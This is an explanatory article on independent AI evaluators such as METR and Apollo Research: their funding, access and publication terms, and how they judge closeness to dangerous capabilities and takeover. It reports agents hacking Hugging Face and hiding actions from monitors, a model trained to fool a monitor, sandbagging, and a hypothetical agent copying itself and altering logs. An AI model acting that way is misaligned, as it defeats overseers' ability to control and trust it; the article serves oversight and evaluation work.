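# What independent evaluators say in public about AI risk, and how they judge closeness to dangerous capabilities and takeover

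## Who the independent evaluators are and what they assess

Independent evaluators are organisations that test AI systems they did not build and do not sell, and publish their views on how dangerous those systems are. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, METR concluded that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) inside four large AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small operation without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

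That sentence seems to mix measurement with judgment, and no single test could have produced it. To write it, METR's staff had to use models that the public had never seen and learn what the companies used them for. They also needed some account of what starting, hiding and defending such an operation would involve, and a way to decide whether incomplete evidence justified the word "plausibly". How far a reader can trust the sentence depends on all of that, and on who METR is.

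AI companies publish judgements of this kind about their own systems, but they hold nearly all the evidence and have a financial interest in the answer. ETV Bharat, in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reported that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged in the same report that outsiders and policymakers struggle to tell how fast AI is improving, because most of the research happens inside the labs. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Such a company gains from a finding that its systems are under control, but it may also gain from a finding that they are alarmingly powerful, so readers can't simply correct for a bias in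 one direction.

Outside testing only partly solves this problem. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complained that safety claims still rest "entirely" on tests that companies run or on vendors that companies pick. That is slightly overstated, since METR's home page lists 15 evaluations of models since March 2023 and marks three as having no company involvement. But all three were of Chinese models, from DeepSeek and the Qwen family, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. METR has worked in partnership with the developer on every evaluation of a closed American model.

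### The organisations and who pays them

Of the seven organisations that matter most here, METR, Redwood Research and SecureBio are nonprofits, Apollo Research and Irregular are companies, and the UK and the US each run a government institute.

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022, according to Business Standard. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations work, under the name ARC Evals, and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent. Its researchers have AI agents do long software, research and hacking tasks without step-by-step human help. METR says its purpose is to find out whether developers are "on track to lose control" of their agents. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things no human intended, and whether anyone would notice.

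METR takes no fee for its assessments. It is funded by donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew and Packard charities and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. The companies it evaluates also subsidize it in kind, with model access and free tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model). METR calls the quantity of tokens significant, and uses them for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

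METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR accepted donations from employees of AI companies, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

METR is also small for the job. Business Standard reports about 35 employees, advertised salaries of up to $503,000, and commitments of around $71 million over six months. Barnes had earlier said that fundraising limited hiring, given what AI companies pay, but more recently she has said that the shortage is of people rather than money. METR also has no legal power to examine anyone. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said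 that it had no formal access arrangements. Its partnerships have since gone well beyond that, but a company can still decline one.

Apollo Research has taken the opposite approach to funding. It specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not give it. It worked under a nonprofit sponsor until it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). The investor 50Y led its first funding round, and a separate product team builds tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Philanthropy still funds some of the research and governance work. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress.

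Apollo Research also thinks evaluators should charge, and under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) it generally asks the companies it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, refuses other grants and investments from companies whose models it tests, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Financial auditors also depend on fees, which puts them under pressure to please clients, who can hire a different auditor if they dislike the results. Apollo's published rules don't address that pressure. It is also unclear how the rules would work if a developer under test bought Apollo's monitoring tools, which Apollo plans to offer first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents. METR avoids this problem by refusing fees, but it depends on donors instead.

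Redwood Research describes itself, in *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, as a nonprofit for AI safety and security research. It focuses on "AI control" rather than routine testing of new models. AI control is the study of how to get useful work out of a model safely, assuming the model may be working against its operators. Redwood advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic on this risk. Redwood matters here because its staff have worked alongside METR's in an investigation of how OpenAI agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, and in a three-week exercise that tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. An EA Forum entry puts Redwood's funding up to July 2022 at more than $9.4 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also names the Survival and Flourishing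 Fund among its supporters, so the two nonprofits have a funder in common.

SecureBio and Irregular each assess one kind of danger. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone do dangerous biology, and its best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test. Open Philanthropy, in *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), recommended a $37,000 grant to measure how human experts perform on that test as a group, which is a harder standard for a model than a virologist working alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that it also supported the test. Governments fund SecureBio too. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium under the research group FAR.AI, to develop biological threat evaluations over three years, after an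 earlier award from the US government.

Irregular does similar work on hacking. SecurityWeek, in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, describes it as an Israeli company, formerly Pattern Labs, that tests how attackers could misuse models such as Claude and ChatGPT and how well the models withstand attack. The venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint led the funding. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular says it has millions in annual revenue and helps vet models' cyber capabilities for the UK government. It presents itself as a builder of defences and does less than METR or Apollo to inform the public about risk.

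The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models with its own staff. It also has ties to other organisations in the field. It funds METR and works with it, and it helped Redwood sketch how a developer might argue that a model could not subvert its controls. METR noted in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the institute had used a METR dataset to check how reliably monitors catch bad behaviour. None of this is improper, but it makes agreement between these organisations weaker evidence than agreement between organisations without such ties.

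Its American counterpart, which in May 2026 was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* that the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities, and quoted the centre's newly appointed director, Chris Fall.

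An executive order then required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Under its new name, it helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents escape their operators' control during training or testing, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) and by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The story also said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI may learn a great deal from its tests, but at present it adds little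 to what the public can read.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

In a hypothetical example, a company runs an AI agent that repairs faulty software on its servers. The agent starts a second copy of itself on a spare machine, though nobody asked it to.

Whether the agent can do this is a question of capability. It has to find the machine, log in and get the copy running. These are ordinary administrator's skills, and the company wants its agent to have them. Evaluators still call a capability dangerous if it could contribute to large-scale harm, whether or not the model ever tries to use it that way.

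Evaluators assess propensity, which is whether the agent would do it if given the chance but not instructed to. METR's report on the four companies covers this under alignment. Evaluators also assess safeguards, including whether a monitor would flag the new process if the agent tried, and whether staff could switch it off.

METR was right to answer the three questions separately, because the answer to one doesn't determine the others. An agent may be able to start a copy but never do so in a million working hours, while another may try often but so clumsily that the monitors catch it each time. The questions also require different evidence. One success shows that the agent can start a copy, but its propensity depends on how often it does so across all the situations it will meet, and a tester can stage only some of them.

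A model's failure in a capability test is much weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. The testers may have given the agent poor tools, or one attempt when it needed ten. Getting a model to show its full ability, through tools, prompts and repeated tries, is called elicitation, and doing it badly makes a model look safer than it is. *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), an interview with METR's founder, includes the topic "Are models showing their full capabilities?" A model may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. METR includes sandbagging in its published dataset of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations.

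In the invented case, a second copy on a spare machine harms nobody by itself. To explain why it would matter, an evaluator needs a threat model, a stated path from the behaviour to a catastrophe. Here, the copy might go unnoticed, gain access to more machines, and alter the logs that would reveal it, until the company can no longer remove it. Such paths can end in AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. Writing the path down is useful because each step requires a particular ability that a tester can look for. It also shows which steps would fail. In these terms, METR's finding about the four companies is that agents could plausibly take the first step but would fail to stay hidden and resist removal.

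A threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which new precautions are required. For example, a company might decide to tighten security once its agent can keep an unauthorised copy running for a week while staff search for it. Setting the threshold early prevents anyone from moving it after seeing the score. A cautious company acts before its model reaches the threshold, because its next model may be better and its tests may have missed something. Filan and Barnes discussed such margins as "capability buffers".

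Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the repair agent's reasoning mentions that the spare machine keeps no logs, a monitor that reads the text can flag the danger before the copy exists. METR's 2025 progress report found such monitors highly effective on problems that a model could not solve without reasoning, largely because the model nearly always wrote out its plan for evading the monitor. The report also found that when researchers trained a small model directly against a monitor built on a far larger one, the small model could learn to fool the monitor.

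### Four kinds of public statement

A test result is the least ambitious thing an evaluator can publish. For example, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that METR had measured the model's time horizon at roughly 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. This means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled human about that long. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was 27 minutes. The model sounds much more advanced if a headline uses the first number, but neither number measures how dangerous it is. An equivalent result for the repair agent would be that it started a working copy in six out of ten attempts.

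A verdict on a model goes further, because it judges results against a threat model. METR cites its August 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. In it, METR asked how much risk of catastrophic loss of control that model, or others in the near future, posed. Someone who gives a verdict on the repair agent has to say whether six successes in ten bring the company anywhere near having a copy of the agent that it cannot remove, which the score alone does not show.

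Evaluators also review the risk reports that companies write about themselves, checking whether the arguments support the conclusions. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026 with a section on AI systems automating research, and METR (2026) replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about model use. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, given the sample size, the wording and how badly calibrated people's answers to such surveys tend to be. METR was not saying that Anthropic's systems were dangerous. If a company claimed that its repair agent is safe because no employee remembers seeing a stray copy, a reviewer would be right to reject that reasoning even if the agent were safe.

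The broadest assessments cover a whole company. In its 2025 progress report, METR planned to assess each developer "as an entity" periodically and combine the results into a public judgement on the industry. It published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May 2026. In November it published an assessment of Anthropic alone, having found that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR now considers periodic company-wide assessment much more promising for risks from misaligned systems than the usual check on a single model at its public release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

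That argument seems right for the repair agent. Its danger depends on how many copies already run inside the company, what permissions they have and whether anybody reads the logs, and testing the model alone reveals none of this. Some of METR's work doesn't fit neatly into any of these four descriptions, such as the Hugging Face investigation, which reconstructed a single event. The company-wide assessment requires the most from the company. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, then redacted a lot of the resulting report. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

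## What evaluators are allowed to see and to publish

The company being evaluated decides most of what an evaluator gets to see, and usually has a say in what the evaluator may publish. These terms vary a lot between engagements, and they changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their offices.

### From agreement to publication

Before testing starts, the two sides agree on what the evaluator will examine. Suppose the company with the repair agent invites an evaluator to study one training run. If the evaluator finds no unauthorised copies there, it still knows very little about the agents already at work on the company's servers. Real engagements have similar limits. The criticisms in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. They don't extend to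 Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, because the Anthropic report under review made no claims about it.

The agreement also covers secrecy. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information unless the company consents. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with. But readers may need that confidential information to judge the risk. For example, whether an unauthorised copy could survive depends mostly on how well the repair agent's monitor works, which is a security detail.

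METR adds its own restrictions, sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among colleagues who know which company made it, and only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on AI companies, and METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims outside official communications, such as that no lab has anything close to some capability. The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR lacks access to something, since this narrows down what it does have. These rules are sensible, but they mean that when someone from METR discusses risk in an interview, the listener doesn't hear the speaker's best evidence and can't take silence about a company as reassurance.

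An evaluator with no special access to a closed model has to use what customers use, so it starts after the release and works behind whatever filters the company applies. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. Early access lets evaluators start before the release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved partway through training) as well as the final candidates for launch. Access to both matters because results from an early checkpoint describe a model that the public will never use, and further training may have made the released model more capable.

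Evaluators can judge the danger inside a company better if they can test models that the company uses but has not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. If a repair agent deletes a log, only its reasoning may show whether it was freeing disk space or covering its tracks. An evaluator who can't read that reasoning can still report the deletion, but has to be much more careful about the motive.

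Sometimes an evaluator reviews the decisive experiment instead of running it. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it retrained the model adversarially to see how dangerous someone else could make it. Because this took a lot of resources, OpenAI asked METR and other outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. Over several weeks it shared records of the tests and collected recommendations, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a reviewer can judge an experiment's design and point out flaws in it, but can't vouch for the result as well as someone who had repeated the experiment.

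Reviews of companies' risk reports depend even more on documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report and other materials, so METR could compare what Anthropic knew with what it told the public. For an earlier review, METR (2025) noted that the public version of Anthropic's report already contained much of the evidence, including test results, an alignment audit and the observed behaviour of released models. A reviewer can use such material to find gaps in an argument, but may never learn of an incident that the documents leave out. Talking to employees, especially in private, is one of the few ways to learn of such incidents.

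Time limits can weaken an evaluation as much as secrecy does. In their investigation of the Hugging Face hack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped on schedule, they would have based their conclusions on a less complete record. They also had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Such an investigation can support a claim that something happened if a human has checked the relevant transcript, but it is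 much weaker evidence that nothing else happened.

Next, the company reads a draft. METR and Redwood said that they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings, and said that apart from these edits and the redactions, the published text left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were shaped by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This admission is unusually candid, and it is uncomfortable because readers can't see where a sentence was softened, as they sometimes can with a redaction.

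When an evaluator publishes, it matters a lot whether a company can suppress the conclusion or only the evidence for it. For its assessment of the four companies, METR wrote a private report for each. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report. So METR could tell the public that agents would struggle to keep a large operation hidden, even if a company objected to printing the details of its monitoring. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. Readers still have to trust METR, because they can't check a conclusion when the details behind it are missing.

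The public learns even less when an evaluator may not reveal that something was redacted. METR and Redwood accepted this condition in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether a topic is missing because the researchers found nothing or because OpenAI removed it. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

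### From GPT-5 to employee-level access

METR produced its August 2025 report on GPT-5 under confidentiality terms. The verdict was METR's, but OpenAI reviewed the text before METR published it and could object to the wording.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company over a long period, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match this and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, although the details of what Faculty could see and how it would report were still open.

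In private negotiations, the companies seem to have offered less. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions and decided what to publish. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, only following its usual practice of redacting confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This could still give OpenAI a good deal of control if it decides what counts as confidential. Evaluators had meanwhile published a letter asking, as minimum conditions,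 for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and the limits of their access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Companies could still protect some evidence, but it would be harder for them to hide that they had done so. If METR could say that a company refused to show it records from a certain month, for example, readers could give its conclusion less weight. Timely publication matters because a finding can't affect how a company uses a model it has already replaced. In a separate proposal that month for assessing the alignment of unreleased models, METR said evaluators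 should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems that Anthropic described as roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only of customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly describe and dispute the redactions as long as it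 doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

This is a clear improvement on the terms of the OpenAI pilot, where METR could not disclose the redactions by itself. But narrow categories can still allow a lot to be redacted, as the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggest. Legal privilege could also cover more than it appears to, since companies often have lawyers run the investigation after a serious incident.

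Reports also differ on whether METR can see the protected material. Reuters' first bulletin, which CNA carried, and the UA.News summary describe the three categories as things Anthropic can redact, which implies that METR may see them but not publish them. Reuters' longer story describes them as off limits. The difference probably matters most for model architecture. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the chain of thought would catch less. An evaluator who knew about the design could say it had lost confidence in the monitors without describing the design, but one who had never seen the design might go on trusting them.

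Anthropic is developing a three-tier system for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and almost as much access as an employee. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. The company was also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

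Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. An evaluator's inexperience is a good reason to let the company correct errors in a draft, but a much weaker reason to let it block publication. Readers would learn less from a favourable review by SecureBio than from one by METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable SecureBio review.

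### What became of OpenAI's pledge

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" and said that assessors would get some of the same resources as its own researchers, depending on what each assessment needed. These could include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the relevant staff.

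METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). METR sets its own priorities within that run, and will see checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and the output of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't settled its scope.

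Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months, has the most detailed terms. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects those conclusions.

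Apollo's rules about employees are stricter. It can speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a model disabled a log last spring, but the log is gone and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo can't report what the engineer said. It can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. A public record of an outright refusal has some value. But the procedure gives reluctant employees good reason to keep quiet, and one of them might be able to disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use.

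The other two engagements are smaller or serve a different purpose. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it cannot make public its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

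The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these projects but concluded that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right. They are short pilots, and none of the four has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Nor do the assessors have access to Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that interviews with employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to hold them. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI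 over copyright.)

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord of September, in which AI companies agreed to independent assessments. That is plausible, because the accord contains no rules on how the assessments should work, but Altman had promised more than the accord requires.

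OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face hack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, the firings may make other employees nervous about talking to assessors. All three researchers have since criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at OpenAI he asked colleagues why auditors were still haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and that nobody had a good answer.

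### How independent the evaluators are

Even the best of these arrangements depends on a company's goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them, and an evaluator that loses access can no longer do much of its work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who runs the AI company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators "know that it comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report supports her, although the pressure they described was fear for outside investigation as a whole, not just for their own access.

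Events since then give some reason to doubt that companies shut out evaluators who criticize them. METR said publicly in May 2026 that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. OpenAI signed new agreements with METR within a month of METR and Redwood publishing flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. But these are only two cases, and both companies were under heavy public pressure to accept scrutiny at the time. They don't show what a company would do if an evaluator's finding threatened a product launch or a share sale.

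The free tokens METR gets from AI companies also create a conflict of interest, though a smaller one. Testing a closed model at length takes a lot of tokens, so accepting them for an evaluation is hard to avoid, and METR gains little else from them. Using them for general research is harder to justify, because METR would have to pay for that use itself if a company withdrew them. METR says it tries to reduce such conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. After its recent fundraising, it could presumably pay for at least some of the tokens it uses for research, which would address the conflict better than disclosure does.

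Goodfire has a more obvious problem. It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but the firm still looks more like a contractor than an outside judge.

People also move between evaluators and AI companies, as METR's founder did. An evaluator's staff could reasonably hope for a well-paid job at a company they have examined, and rules against holding shares or taking donations don't address this. But people who have never worked on frontier models may not know where to look for problems, so a ban on hiring from the companies would probably make evaluations worse.

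The companies worry instead that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another company at the same time. An observer from the company would defeat the purpose of a private interview. The ban seems more reasonable, and METR already keeps sensitive projects separate internally. However, METR's *Updates* page lists two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

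A ban on working at two companies would make evaluations harder to staff, however, because there are so few evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. Six people are also a large share of METR's small staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that evaluators with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and that a small team that also has to design its own tests will leave much of it unread. He wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

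Krell is right if "audit" means certifying that nothing is badly wrong, but a small team can still find serious problems. In March 2026 METR described how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The two researchers in the OpenAI pilot found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Findings like these hold however many documents went unread. But an evaluator would have to check almost everything to show that no other vulnerabilities remain, and six people can't do that. AI agents can help with the reading, but Greenblatt's experience with them suggests it would be rash to count them as extra staff.

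Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison is unfavorable to the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and draw on decades of experience. The legal position differs even more. American bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't choose a friendlier examiner or dismiss the current one. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order the company to fix failing safeguards. But METR is better placed to inform the public, because it can publish its findings without permission, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential.

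## The scenarios and thresholds behind a verdict on a model

An evaluator's verdict on a model depends on the test results, on which catastrophe the evaluator is worried about, and on how capable the evaluator thinks a model would need to be to cause that catastrophe. A reader can therefore accept all the test results and still reject the verdict.

### How evaluators build a verdict

An evaluator who fears that the company will be unable to remove the repair agent first lists what the agent would have to do: get into other machines, install itself there, pay for or steal computing power, and try something else when staff shut a copy down. The evaluator then sets tasks that require these abilities but are easier than actually evading removal. If the agent can't install itself on a machine even when the evaluator supplies the password, it almost certainly couldn't do so while staff were hunting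 for it.

If a model fails easy tasks, an evaluator can be fairly confident that it couldn't carry out the whole operation. Once models start to pass, the evaluator's judgment becomes harder, because a model that passes may still be far from being able to do so.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the claim that the model can't cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what has to be true for such an argument to work. A red team (people who play the attacker) must have found the ways in which the model or its users could cause the catastrophe, and turned them into test tasks. The model must fail those tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training aimed at the tasks) that brings out whatever ability it has. It must also stay incapable for as long as people use it, however they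 modify it. The red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the users and the model. According to the paper, this last condition could be difficult to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. It also gets harder to justify with each generation of models, since a more capable model may find routes that the red team missed.

Real evaluations have fallen short of this standard. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for a widely used model, with red lines and evidence that the model doesn't cross them, but doesn't claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems. In August 2025, METR still listed stronger fine-tuning as something future assessments might need. Evaluators have mostly relied on a margin instead. If the model seems far below the dangerous level, the tests can miss a lot without making the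 verdict wrong.

### The verdicts on GPT-4 and o3

METR's predecessor at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the earliest such verdict, in March 2023. It tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously and gather resources, and OpenAI reported the conclusion that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so. OpenAI called the risk speculative. METR explained on an earlier version of its home page that it started with this risk because nobody could easily put an upper limit on the damage from misaligned systems that copied themselves and resisted shutdown.

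In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) counted a system as capable of autonomous replication and adaptation if it could make money, use the money to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its strategy when the current one failed. They deliberately did not require it to be able to escape from its developer, so that a verdict of "not capable" would still hold if someone stole the model.

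The researchers built four agents, three from versions of GPT-4 and one from Anthropic's Claude, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a filesystem. The hardest included fine-tuning another language model and stealing a real student's university login with a phishing email. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails. When a model refused a task, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan, and the run continued. This was reasonable because the researchers were testing what the models could do rather than what they tended to do.

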